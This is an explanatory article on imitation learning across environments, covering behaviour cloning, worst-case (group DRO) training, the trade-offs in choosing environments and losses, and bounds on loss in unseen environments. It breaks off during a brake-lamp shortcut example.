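# Imitation Learning Across Environments: Minimising Worst-Case Loss and What It Guarantees in New Ones

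## Learning a policy from recorded demonstrations

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a system learns a task by copying someone or something that already does it well. For driving, Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, trace the idea to ALVINN, a neural network that Dean Pomerleau trained in 1988 to imitate a human driver. Engineers now use imitation to build driving software and control robots, and medical researchers use it to model how clinicians treat patients. The system usually learns from recordings made in particular cities, hospitals or kitchens, but it often has to work somewhere else. How much recordings from some places reveal about behaviour in another is therefore a practical question as well as a theoretical one.

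### Policy, expert and imitation loss

An agent is anything that acts, such as a car, a robot arm or dosing software. At each moment it receives an observation $x$ and takes an action $a$. A policy is the rule for choosing the action based on the observation. It may assign either a single action to each observation or a probability $\pi(a\mid x)$ to every available action.

*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines the expert, the source of the behaviour to copy, as one or more proficient agents, which need not be human. For example, a slow planning algorithm can serve as the expert for a fast neural network. The survey also points out that each record contains little information. At a crossroads, the learner receives the label "turn right" but isn't told that the expert would have turned right four times out of five.

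One run of the task produces a trajectory, the sequence of observations and actions $(x_0,a_0,x_1,a_1,\dots,x_T,a_T)$. In robotics, a person often steers the robot with a joystick or similar device (teleoperation) while a computer stores each observation with the command that followed. Splitting all the trajectories into steps gives $M$ pairs $(x_j,a_j)$.

Behaviour cloning treats this pool as an ordinary prediction problem: given the observation, predict what the expert did. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, derives the usual objective from a simple consideration. A good copy should make the recorded actions probable. If the pairs are independent, the probability of all the recorded actions together is the product of the terms $\pi(a_j\mid x_j)$. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns a quantity to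 maximise into one to minimise:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,a)\sim p_E}\big[-\ln \pi(a\mid x)\big]\ \approx\ \min_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}-\ln \pi(a_j\mid x_j).$$

Here $p_E$ is the distribution of observations and actions that the expert's behaviour generates. The quantity in brackets is an imitation loss, which measures how far the policy departs from the expert. Santana acknowledges that independence is a simplifying assumption, since consecutive actions in one drive are clearly related.

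If the driver braked, a policy that gave braking a probability of 0.9 incurs a loss of about 0.11 on that step, and one that gave it 0.1 incurs 2.30. The loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a single confident mistake can outweigh many good predictions. Even a policy that copies the expert perfectly can have a loss above zero. If the expert turns right 80% of the time and left 20% of the time in situations that look identical, a policy with exactly those probabilities has an average loss of about 0.50. When actions are continuous, as steering angles are, the usual loss is the squared distance between the policy's action and the expert's. Up to a constant and a scale factor, this is also the negative log-probability of the expert's action, under a bell curve of fixed width centred on the policy's action.

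The loss is averaged over situations that the expert met, so even a very low loss does not indicate how well a policy acts elsewhere. This matters because the policy's own small errors may carry it into situations the expert never entered, where further errors accumulate.

### Why the recordings are often all there is

In *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2023) work in what they call the strictly batch setting, which others call offline. The learner has a fixed set of trajectories. It cannot act in the environment or ask the expert further questions, and it observes no reward (a numerical score for how well things went).

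Self-driving comes close to this description. Recordings are plentiful because a car with sensors produces them whenever somebody drives it. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), from the robotaxi company Waymo, used about 500 thousand hours of driving. Karnchanachari and colleagues released the much smaller public nuPlan dataset, which contains 1,282 hours, all driven by hand. They insisted on human driving because a policy trained on logs that include automated driving may copy the automation's faults.

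In reinforcement learning, the main alternative to imitation, the learner tries actions and adjusts its policy according to the reward that follows. On a public road, some of those actions would cause collisions. Karnchanachari and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning studies of driving rely on simulation for this reason, although they also cite a few that used real cars.

Asking the expert is also hard. A log records what the driver did in the situation that arose, but not what the same driver would have done half a metre further left. Engineers at the car maker Xiaomi EV ran into this limit in *DriveZero* (2026). They wanted to train on altered destinations but could not use human data, because nobody had driven the trajectories those destinations required. An expert could sit beside the learner and supply the missing answers, but then an unfinished policy would have to drive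 the car.

The remaining option is to define good driving as a reward function and optimise it, but attempts so far give reasons for caution. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applied eight simple sanity checks to published reward functions and found pervasive flaws. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a driving reward has to balance competing aims such as safety and efficiency, and that the task depends on the region, the weather and the type of road.

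*Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) used over 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco to compare behaviour cloning with a policy that learned in simulation from reward alone. The reward penalised closeness to other vehicles and to the edge of the road. On the hardest 1% of test scenarios, the reward-trained policy collided or left the road in 5.29% of cases, against 9.74% for cloning. Over all scenarios, however, it failed more often (6.66% against 4.35%) and covered only 78% of the human driver's distance, against 99% for cloning. It also swerved and accelerated abruptly. The reward had no term for progress or smoothness. Human drivers demonstrate both without anyone having to specify them, which is a large part of the appeal of imitation.

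The same constraints are more severe in intensive care. In *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026) used the records of 47,144 stays to train policies that recommend hourly doses of sedatives and painkillers. Working from records avoids the ethical problem of experimenting on patients. Their method optimised a reward computed from the records and added a behaviour-cloning term to keep the doses near those the clinicians had given. One version of the reward penalised only reported pain, and another also penalised death up to 30 days after discharge, with ten times the weight.

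The results depended heavily on the choice of reward. Mortality tended to be higher when the clinicians' doses agreed more closely with the pain-only policy (a correlation of 0.119) and lower when they agreed more closely with the policy trained on both aims (−0.316). Because the data are old records and sicker patients receive different drugs, these correlations do not establish what either policy would do to a patient. Romero-Hernández and Camara compared proposed doses with recorded ones because they had no model that provably predicts what would have happened under other doses. For the same reason, Bica and colleagues could score a policy for mechanical ventilation only by how often it matched the clinicians' decisions.

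### Methods that act or ask

Other methods escape some of these limits by requiring something that the offline setting lacks. The table compares what each one needs during training.

| Method | Data at the start | Learner acts in the environment | Expert answers new questions | Needs a reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Expert trajectories | No | No | No |
| DAgger | Expert trajectories | Yes | Yes | No |
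| Adversarial imitation (GAIL) | Expert trajectories | Yes | No | No; it learns a substitute |
| Reinforcement learning | None | Yes | No | Yes |
| Offline reinforcement learning | Recorded behaviour with rewards | No | No | Yes |

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, begins with behaviour cloning. The learner then performs the task itself, and the expert labels each situation it reached with the right action. These labelled situations are added to the training data, the learner is retrained on the larger dataset, and the cycle repeats. In early rounds the expert can take control at random steps, with a probability that falls each round, which limits the damage a poor policy can do. Santana reports that in the original tests DAgger beat behaviour cloning at a kart-racing game and at Super Mario Bros. Mistakes in a video game do little harm, and the expert for Super Mario Bros. was a planning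 algorithm, which could keep labelling situations without tiring.

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) needs no further answers from the expert. It trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and rewards the learner for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. Training alternates between the two networks. The method requires extensive trial and error, which Santana describes as potentially risky on physical systems.

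Both methods expose the learner to the consequences of its own actions, which behaviour cloning never does. An engineer who has only recordings cannot run the learner, so the comparison has limited practical value.

### What simulators change

The Xiaomi engineers trained a driving policy from scratch by reinforcement learning in a simulator, where crashes do no harm. They ran up to 196,608 scenes in parallel and copied no human trajectories. They then tested the policy on nuPlan in closed loop, meaning that its own actions determined what it observed next. It averaged 93.0 points out of 100 over six test settings, and in all six it outscored a replay of the human driver's recorded path. This is strong evidence that recorded human driving is not an upper limit on a policy's performance, at least in a simulator.

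Each simulated scene still began from a real log, and the other road users either repeated their logged movements or followed a rule. Vehicles followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's speed from its distance to the car in front. *DriveZero* acknowledges that neither kind of traffic responds as real drivers do. A replayed car will even drive into a vehicle that has strayed from its logged path. *Imitation Is Not Enough* examined 40 failures of its combined imitation-and-reward policy, and 15 were of this sort. Karnchanachari and colleagues also suspect that a planner built on the Intelligent Driver Model gains an unfair advantage when the simulated traffic follows the same formula. Someone also still has to write the reward, which in *DriveZero* combined penalties for serious events, a bonus for reaching the goal and six scores for driving quality. The evidence from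 real traffic is more limited and comes from a small fleet and a demonstration on a crowded urban road.

A simulator can replace recorded demonstrations in a city that has none. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) build one from a lane-level map, speed limits and traffic density, and let a policy from another city practise in it. They base this design on the hypothesis that the map determines much of the difference in good driving between cities. Such a simulator leaves out anything local drivers do for reasons that aren't in the map, except where interactions between simulated cars happen to reproduce it.

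Medical simulators need more work. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains policies on fixed data from 100 simulated patients and tests them in closed loop on ten others, which helps compare algorithms. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (2026), which uses a sepsis simulator derived from hospital records, warns that its scores "are not clinical evidence". One reason for caution, according to *Medical world models* (2026), is that a simulator fitted to patient records can amplify their bias, because physicians' behaviour, institutional practice and the selection of patients for treatment all shaped those records.

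A simulator lets a policy interact with its environment, which recordings do not, but the simulated setting differs from the real one. The simulator is in effect one more environment, and a policy trained in it still has to transfer to the real setting.

### Why recordings come in environments

An environment is a setting with its own observations, dynamics and mix of situations. Recordings divide naturally into environments. A hospital's records cover its own patients and staff, and a robot's demonstrations come from one machine in one room. Driving companies expand city by city, and Wang and colleagues describe the usual practice of collecting fresh demonstrations in each new city as slow and expensive.

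Bica and colleagues let observations and dynamics vary between environments while the set of possible actions stays the same. To see what else can vary, it helps to separate the actual situation $s_t$ from what the agent observes of it, $x_t$. The probability of a trajectory in environment $e$, together with its underlying situations, is then

$$p_e=\mu_e(s_0)\prod_t O_e(x_t\mid s_t)\;\pi_{E,e}(a_t\mid s_t)\;T_e(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

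Each factor can change from one place to the next, and the consequences for a cloned policy differ.

The term $O_e$ covers appearance, such as weather, lighting, scenery and camera angle. Changes in appearance alter the policy's input but not the right action. Bica and colleagues isolate this kind of change in the arcade game Beam Rider by tilting the picture ten degrees to the left or right in the training environments and leaving it level in the test. Recordings may also omit some conditions entirely. Karnchanachari and colleagues excluded heavy rain and night driving from nuPlan because either would have degraded their automatic scene labelling, so its 1,282 hours of recordings contain neither.

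The starting distribution $\mu_e$ governs which situations are common, though the dynamics and the expert's choices also affect which ones come up later. For example, crowded casino drop-off points are common in Las Vegas, and double-parked cars are common in Boston. A change in frequency alone can change a policy's average loss substantially, even when the policy and the expert's rule stay the same. A hypothetical policy might have a loss of 0.1 in ordinary traffic and 2.0 around double-parked cars. Its average loss would be about 0.20 in a city where double-parked cars appear in 5% of situations, and 0.67 in a city where they appear in 30%.

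The dynamics, $T_e$, describe how the situation responds to an action. A loaded van takes longer to stop than an empty one, two robot arms may move differently under the same command, and drivers in one city may yield where drivers in another would not. Behaviour cloning compares the policy's actions with the demonstrator's one step at a time, so a change in dynamics affects its loss only by changing which situations come up. The effect is far more direct when the policy is controlling a vehicle.

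The last factor, $\pi_{E,e}$, is the expert's behaviour, which follows local convention. Drivers in Singapore keep left, drivers in Pittsburgh have their own customs about who goes first at a left turn, and hospitals have their own habits of treatment. This kind of difference is the hardest for imitation because the same observation may call for different actions. On an empty, unmarked road, a policy may have no clue whether it is in Boston or Singapore. If it gives each side of the road a probability of one half, its loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.69, in both cities. Any other split increases the loss in one of them, so this policy minimises the worst-case loss, even though a car following it would choose the wrong side half the time. Real roads usually offer clues, such as signs, parked cars or the lane directions on a map, and a policy that uses them can follow both conventions.

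Real places differ in several of these ways at once. Boston and Singapore have different road layouts and drive on different sides of the road, so if a policy trained in one does poorly in the other, that result alone is not enough to identify the cause. Collecting data from more places improves coverage, but the policy may still be used in a city the data doesn't include. *ScenePilot-4K* (Wang, 2026) describes 3,847 hours of video from 1,210 cities in 63 countries and regions, including both left-hand and right-hand traffic, whereas most driving benchmarks cover between one and six cities.

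Let $R_e(\pi)$ be the imitation loss of policy $\pi$ in environment $e$. An engineer can estimate this loss in any recorded environment by testing the policy on recordings held out from training, but has no data from which to estimate $R_{e'}(\pi)$ for a new environment $e'$. The known losses imply nothing about the unknown one without some premise that connects the environments, since experts in the new environment might do the opposite of everything on record. Bica and colleagues aim for a low loss in the worst environment of an entire family, most of it unseen, and acknowledge that this is difficult to optimise directly when nothing specific is known about the family. An engineer can, however, compute the worst loss among the recorded environments.

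## Minimising the worst loss across training environments

Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the whole family of environments in which somebody might use a policy, and let $\mathcal{E}_{\text{train}}$ be the part of the family that has recordings. There are then two worst cases to keep apart:

$$R_{\text{all}}(\pi)=\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}}R_e(\pi),\qquad R_{\text{train}}(\pi)=\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{train}}}R_e(\pi).$$

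Bica and colleagues aim to minimise the first, but an engineer with only recordings has to settle for the second:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{train}}}R_e(\pi).$$

The min-max objective minimises $R_{\text{train}}$, the policy's worst loss across the training environments. Every training environment belongs to the family, so $R_{\text{train}}$ never exceeds $R_{\text{all}}$, the worst loss across the whole family. If $R_{\text{train}}$ is high, the policy must do badly somewhere in the family, but a low $R_{\text{train}}$ puts no limit on how badly it does in the family's other environments.

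The rule with the lowest maximum loss in training can have a far higher maximum than another rule over the whole family of environments. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives an example in which the task is to predict a number $Y$ from two measurements. The first, $X_1$, is a cause of $Y$, which equals $X_1$ plus random noise. The second, $X_2$, is an effect of $Y$ and equals $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. In one training environment $X_1$ and the noise in $Y$ both have variance 10, and in the other both have variance 20. Among linear rules with squared loss, the min-max choice is $\hat Y=\tfrac{1}{21}X_1+\tfrac{20}{21}X_2$, whose larger training loss is about 0.95. The rule $\hat Y=X_1$ has training losses of 10 and 20. But the family also contains environments in which something other than $Y$ sets $X_2$, for instance at one million. There the min-max rule has a loss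 of about $9\times10^{11}$, while the loss of $\hat Y=X_1$ is still only the variance of the noise in $Y$.

### Two towns and two policies

The min-max objective can select a different policy from average-loss training, even within the training environments. Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, write the average loss as a mixture. If a share $p_e$ of the recordings comes from environment $e$, the average loss is $\sum_e p_e R_e(\pi)$, so each environment's loss is weighted by its share of the recordings.

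Suppose that 90% of the recordings come from town A and 10% from town B, and that training could produce either of two policies.

| | Loss in town A | Loss in town B | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Policy 2 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.282 | 0.30 |

Policy 1 has half the average loss of policy 2, because its poor performance in town B affects only a tenth of the data. Policy 2 has the lower worst-case loss, but choosing it over policy 1 nearly triples the loss in town A to cut the loss in town B by two fifths. The table does not contain enough information to judge whether that is a good trade.

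Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, show the same trade-off in a simple classification problem with a majority and a minority group. Average-loss training classified 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority correctly, while min-max training classified 83% and 82% correctly. They report that average accuracy rose from 77.5% to 82.5%, but that average weights the two groups equally. If the majority makes up more than about 63% of cases, min-max training lowers overall accuracy.

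### Training as a game between weights and policy

Training directly on the maximum is awkward. Only the worst environment would influence the policy at any step, and a small change in the losses can switch which environment that is. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, work with an equivalent form, in which each environment has a weight $q_e$:

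$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{train}}} q_e R_e(\pi),\qquad q_e\ge 0,\quad \sum_e q_e=1.$$

A weighted average of the losses in the training environments is never larger than the largest loss, and it equals that loss when its environment has all the weight, so maximising over the weights gives the worst-case loss. Each choice of weights also defines a mixture of the training environments, so if the worst-case loss is low, the loss is low on every such mixture. When the groups of data are fixed in advance, as towns are, minimising the worst-case loss is called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO.

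The problem is now a game with two players. One adjusts the weights to make the weighted loss large, and the other adjusts the policy to make it small. In the version that Konti and colleagues set out, one round has three steps, which in their method use a more cautious estimate of each loss:

1. Multiply each weight by the exponential of its environment's loss: $m_e=q_e\exp(\eta R_e(\pi))$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
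2. Divide by the total, so that the weights again add up to one: $q_e\leftarrow m_e/\sum_{e'}m_{e'}$.
3. Change the policy's parameters a little in the direction that most reduces $\sum_e q_eR_e(\pi)$.

The first two steps perform exponentiated gradient ascent. With policy 1, equal weights on the two towns and a step size of 1, the multipliers are $e^{0.10}\approx1.105$ for A and $e^{0.50}\approx1.649$ for B, so the new weights are about 0.40 and 0.60. If the losses stayed the same, a second round would give 0.31 and 0.69. In practice the policy also changes, getting better in B and somewhat worse in A. The weight on B keeps growing relative to the weight on A as long as B has the higher loss. Either the two losses become equal, or B is irreducibly harder and ends up with nearly all the weight.

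Engineers usually move the weights far more slowly. *ProMix* (Sima, Xue and Guo, 2026), a method for weighting robot datasets, uses a step size of 0.01. With the same losses, one update would give weights of 0.499 and 0.501, and reaching 0.40 and 0.60 would take a hundred updates. *ProMix* also adds a term that favours evenly spread weights, because without it the weights collapsed onto a few noisy datasets.

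Sagawa and colleagues reduce the work per round further. Their algorithm draws one environment at random and one example from it, updates that environment's weight, and scales the policy's gradient step by the new weight. They found that an earlier algorithm, which selected the environment with the worst average loss at each iteration, was unstable in some settings. Training with their algorithm takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. Every training example needs an environment label, but the finished policy acts on its observations alone.

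### What is known about convergence

The best guarantees apply when each environment's loss is a convex function of the policy's parameters, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A linear policy with squared loss meets this condition. Sagawa and colleagues prove that, if the losses, gradients and parameters are also bounded, averaging the parameters over $T$ updates gives a policy whose expected worst-case loss exceeds the lowest possible by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving the excess takes four times as many updates.

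The number of samples needed also grows with the number of environments, $m$. Under the bound of Sagawa and colleagues, it grows as $m^2\log m$. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, reduce this to $m\log m$, which is within a logarithmic factor of a known lower limit. Going from 5 towns to 50 then multiplies the requirement by about 24, instead of by more than 200 under the older bound. *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) cites a still tighter bound, in which the samples needed for a more complex model are added to those needed for more environments, instead of the two being multiplied. All of these bounds assume that the learner can draw fresh samples from any environment at will. In the offline setting it can only reuse the recordings, so the algorithm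 approaches the smallest worst-case loss on the recordings, which may differ from the smallest one in the towns themselves.

Most modern policies are neural networks, whose losses are not convex. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), which extends group DRO, gives a $1/\sqrt{T}$ guarantee only for the case in which the network's internal features stay fixed, which it describes as idealised. For the general problem, Lin, Jin and Jordan (2024), in *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization*, point out that the policy and the weights may cycle forever or diverge if they move at the same speed. They prove that the method settles if the policy takes much smaller steps than the weights, so that the weights have time to track the worst case. However, it settles at a point where the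 worst-case loss is nearly flat, and a better policy may exist elsewhere. With randomly sampled data, halving the tolerance for "nearly flat" multiplies their bound on the work required by 256. Their algorithm moves the weights in straight steps and then projects them back into the allowed range, so the proof does not directly cover the exponential update.

One shortcut is to find good weights once and then train on the weighted average of the environments' losses. Sagawa and colleagues prove that when the losses are convex, the min-max policy is always among the minimisers of some fixed weighted average. For non-convex losses, they construct a counterexample in which the min-max solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while minimising any weighted average gives a worst-case loss of 1.0. Słowik and Bottou show that the usual game-like algorithms also miss min-max solutions of this kind, so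 in practice such an algorithm does much the same as training on a well-chosen mixture.

These positions are compatible, but in practice nobody knows beforehand which mixture to choose. The obvious guess is to weight every group equally. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on the task of judging whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another. Equal weighting gave 64.8% accuracy in the worst group, slightly below the 66.4% from average-loss training, while group DRO reached 77.7%.

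A more basic problem arises when the network is large enough to fit every recording. Its loss is then close to zero in every training environment, so the average and the maximum are nearly equal. Sagawa and colleagues found this when training networks to tell blond hair from dark in photographs of celebrities, with groups defined by hair colour and gender. Group DRO and average-loss training both classified at least 99.9% of the training photographs correctly in every group, but only 41.1% of new photographs from the worst group. With a strong penalty on large parameters, neither method could fit all the training photographs, and accuracy on new photographs from the worst group was 86.7% for group DRO and 37.8% for average-loss training.

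Robot imitation can have the same problem. Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Mix*, note that some robot datasets contain as few as 100 demonstrations and that large policies commonly reach near-zero loss on them, so they stop training early. Because small groups are easier to overfit, Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding $C/\sqrt{n_e}$ to each group's loss, where $n_e$ is the group's number of examples and $C$ is a constant. This raised worst-group accuracy on a bird classification task from 84.6% to 90.5%.

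### What the designer has to choose

The formula does not define what counts as an environment. Hejna and colleagues divided one robot dataset into 32 groups by the scene where people recorded the demonstrations, and a larger collection into 11 groups, one for each contributing dataset. They note that a group could be as small as a single trajectory.

This choice can reverse the ranking of two policies. In the two-town example, policy 2 is the min-max choice when each town is one environment. Now suppose that a fifth of the recordings in town B come from night driving, and that policy 2's average loss of 0.30 there comes from a loss of 0.20 by day and 0.70 by night, while policy 1's loss is 0.50 at both times. If the designer treats day and night in B as separate environments, the worst-case loss is 0.70 for policy 2 and 0.50 for policy 1, so policy 1 becomes the min-max choice. Policy 1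 is also the min-max choice if the designer merges all the data into one environment, because the worst-case loss is then the average loss over all the data.

Splitting an environment can never lower a given policy's worst-case loss, because the loss of the whole is an average of the losses of its parts. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) illustrates this with a dataset of online comments. The usual 16 groups combine a toxicity label with one of eight demographic identities. When the evaluation added groups for pairs of identities, making 72 in all, worst-group performance fell for every method, including group DRO trained on the original groups. Finer groups also hold less data. If each recording becomes its own environment, the objective minimises the loss on the single worst recording, which may just be a mistake.

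The labels need not be perfect, however. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the hair-colour experiment, replacing the gender label with a related attribute, whether the person wore lipstick. They also added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, not far below the 86.7% with exact labels. This is encouraging for driving, where a designer might have to use the city as a rough stand-in for local habits. But lipstick is closely related to gender, so we can learn little from this result about labels that miss the relevant difference altogether.

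The loss function also affects which environment is the worst. Suppose a policy's steering is off by 0.1 at every step in town A, but in town B it is off by 1.0 at one step in twenty and perfect otherwise. Town A has the higher mean absolute error (0.10 against 0.05), but town B has the higher mean squared error (0.05 against 0.01). Robot recordings contain many outlying actions, which can inflate a dataset's squared or absolute loss and increase the weight it receives. Hejna and colleagues therefore sorted each component of the action into bins and used the log-probability of the correct bin instead. Weights computed with continuous actions led to significantly worse robot performance.

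The maximum is meaningful only if a loss of 0.3 in one environment is as bad as a loss of 0.3 in another. This can fail simply because the environments use different units. A one-centimetre error has a squared loss of 0.0001 when measured in metres and 0.155 when measured in inches, and Hejna and colleagues note that robot datasets do use different units. They tested the effect of scale by combining real demonstrations with a second group whose actions they had replaced with random noise. Neither the policy nor a reference policy used for comparison could learn the noise, so most of the weight should have gone to the real demonstrations. When they rescaled the real actions to lie between −1 and 1, the noise received 94.3% of the weight, because its actions were larger on average. When they gave both groups the same mean and spread, the noise received 15.8%. Rescaling also involves a judgement,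 since it makes a small slip in a delicate task count as much as a large one in a coarse task.

Losses in the same units may still not be comparable, because even a perfect copy of an inconsistent expert has a loss above zero. If the lowest possible loss in town B were 0.50, a policy's loss in town A could rise from 0.10 to 0.49 without changing the maximum. Słowik and Bottou describe a similar case, where one environment has bad cameras, so the objective amounts to training for that environment alone and small gains there can come with massive losses everywhere else. They argue that every min-max problem assumes some way of comparing losses, and that subtracting an explicit baseline from each loss, as in excess loss, at least makes the assumption visible.

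Zhang and colleagues propose a different remedy, minimising the average of the $k$ largest losses. With $k=1$ this is the min-max objective, and with $k=m$ it is an equally weighted average. Słowik and Bottou recommend first training a separate model for each environment to see what is achievable. If the model trained only on town B is unacceptable there, a min-max policy for both towns will also be unacceptable in town B, and the engineer should look for better data or a better model.

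### When average loss is the better objective

The min-max objective ignores how much the policy will be used in each environment, even if the engineer knows this. Suppose that a share $w_e$ of future driving will take place in town $e$, and that the towns otherwise stay as recorded. The expected loss is then exactly $\sum_e w_eR_e(\pi)$, so the policy that minimises this sum is the best on average. With 90% of the driving in town A, choosing policy 2 for its better worst case would raise the expected loss from 0.14 to 0.282. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes more generally that group DRO tends to have lower average accuracy because ordinary training optimises the average directly.

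A town's share of the recordings may differ from its share of future use. Multiplying the loss on each example from town $e$ by $w_e/p_e$ corrects for the difference. If the two towns will see equal use, each example from B gets a weight of 5 and each example from A a weight of a little over 0.5. The average losses are then nearly equal, at 0.30 for policy 1 and 0.29 for policy 2.

This argument assumes that a gain in one town can make up for a loss in another. Residents of town B might reasonably object, since they would bear five times the loss so that driving in A could be more accurate. If a poor result in any one place is unacceptable in itself, as it may be in a hospital, knowing the proportions does not settle the question.

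If the goal is to minimise total loss, a rough estimate of how the driving will be split between towns may be enough to choose a policy. Policy 1 has the lower expected loss whenever town A accounts for more than about 53% of the driving, so an engineer who knows only that the share will be between 60% and 95% can still choose policy 1.

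## What a low worst-case loss guarantees in a new environment

Suppose a policy's loss is at most 0.30 in every recorded town. Whether this bound also holds in a new town depends on how the new town relates to the recorded ones. The simplest assumption is that the new town is a mixture of them.

### Mixtures of the training environments

Let $P_e(x,a)$ be the distribution of observations and expert actions in environment $e$, and let $\ell(\pi;x,a)$ be the policy's loss on a single pair. Then $R_e(\pi)$ is the average of $\ell$ under $P_e$. A mixture of environments with weights $q$ has the distribution $P_q=\sum_e q_eP_e$. According to a proposition in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021), minimising the worst loss over all such mixtures is the same problem as minimising the worst loss over the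 training environments.

The proof starts from the fact that an average is linear in the distribution, so the loss on a mixture is the weighted average of the losses:

$$R_q(\pi)=\int\sum_e q_eP_e(x,a)\,\ell(\pi;x,a)\,d(x,a)=\sum_e q_eR_e(\pi).$$

As with the weights in group DRO, the largest weighted average is simply the largest single loss. For every policy, therefore,

$$\max_q R_q(\pi)=\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{train}}}R_e(\pi).$$

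The proof does not depend on the form of the policy or how it was trained. A policy trained to minimise average loss has the same guarantee if its loss is at most 0.30 in every recorded town.

The guarantee is narrow, however, because mixing changes only how often things happen. Mixing recordings from clear days and days of dense fog can produce a year with some of each, but it cannot produce light mist. Mixing also adds no new behaviour. If the experts in all the training towns do the same thing at a given observation, the expert in any mixture does it too, so a town with familiar streets but a different right-of-way rule is outside the set of mixtures. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* that each training environment adds at most one direction of variation, however complex the data. The mixtures of five towns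 vary in only four independent ways.

Two further limits apply even inside the set. First, $R_e$ is the true loss in a town, which an engineer can only estimate from recordings. In one of the bird-photograph experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, accuracy fell by 15.4 percentage points between training and test data in the smallest group, compared with 1.0 in the largest. Second, a low imitation loss does not establish that a car controlled by the policy would complete its journey.

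### Environments outside the mixtures

Most new towns will not be exact mixtures of old ones. A second bound covers any new environment, at the price of a term for its distance from the nearest mixture. The distance here is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\max_A|P(A)-Q(A)|=\tfrac12\int|P-Q|.$$

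It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap.

Suppose that the loss on a single pair always lies between 0 and $B$, and let $P'$ be the distribution in the new environment. The difference between the new loss and the loss on a mixture is

$$R'(\pi)-R_q(\pi)=\int(P'-P_q)\,\ell\;\le\; B\int_{P'>P_q}(P'-P_q)=B\,\mathrm{TV}(P',P_q).$$

The inequality comes from imagining the worst arrangement of losses. The difference is largest if the policy has the maximum loss $B$ wherever the new environment has more probability than the mixture, and no loss anywhere else. Choosing the nearest mixture and applying the earlier result gives

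$$R'(\pi)\;\le\;\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{train}}}R_e(\pi)\;+\;B\,\min_q\mathrm{TV}(P',P_q).$$

If the loss is the share of wrong actions, $B=1$. The logarithmic loss has no upper limit, so the bound does not apply to it directly. An engineer can fix this by requiring the policy to give every available action a probability of at least, say, 0.01. Then $B=\ln 100\approx4.61$, and the loss in a new town at a distance of 0.10 can exceed the worst training loss by at most about 0.46.

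Total variation is a harsh measure for camera images. If the new town's cameras add a faint tint to every picture, no picture there matches any recorded one. The distance is then 1, and the bound is no better than the fact that losses never exceed $B$. Several published bounds have the same shape but use a more forgiving distance:

- Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching*, count only differences that classifiers from a chosen family can detect. Rosenfeld and colleagues object that their bound also grows with the largest discrepancy between pairs of training environments.
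- A related theorem in the survey *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) assumes that only the distribution of observations changes. It adds a term for the lowest combined loss that any single predictor could achieve in the new environment and the nearest mixture.
- *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. A faint tint then counts as a small change, provided that a small change in the input can change the loss only a little. Neural networks do not always have this property.

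None of these distances is known until someone collects data in the new environment. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (2025), which derives guarantees for controllers trained by imitation, therefore treats it as infeasible, without further assumptions, to guarantee in advance how a learned model will generalise beyond its training data.

### A brake lamp as a shortcut

A small example shows how much the distance term can matter. Suppose a car's camera sees the road and a brake lamp on the dashboard. The policy has to choose between braking and driving on, which are equally common. The lamp responds to the driver's pedal, so it is a shortcut feature, meaning that it predicts the expert's action in the recordings but does not cause it. In a third town, with no recordings, most cars have the lamp wired the other way round. The view of the road predicts the expert's action less accurately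 than the lamp does in the recordings, but it is equally accurate in every town.

| | Town 1 (training) | Town 2 (training) | Town 3 (new) | Worst training error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the lamp policy | 5% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
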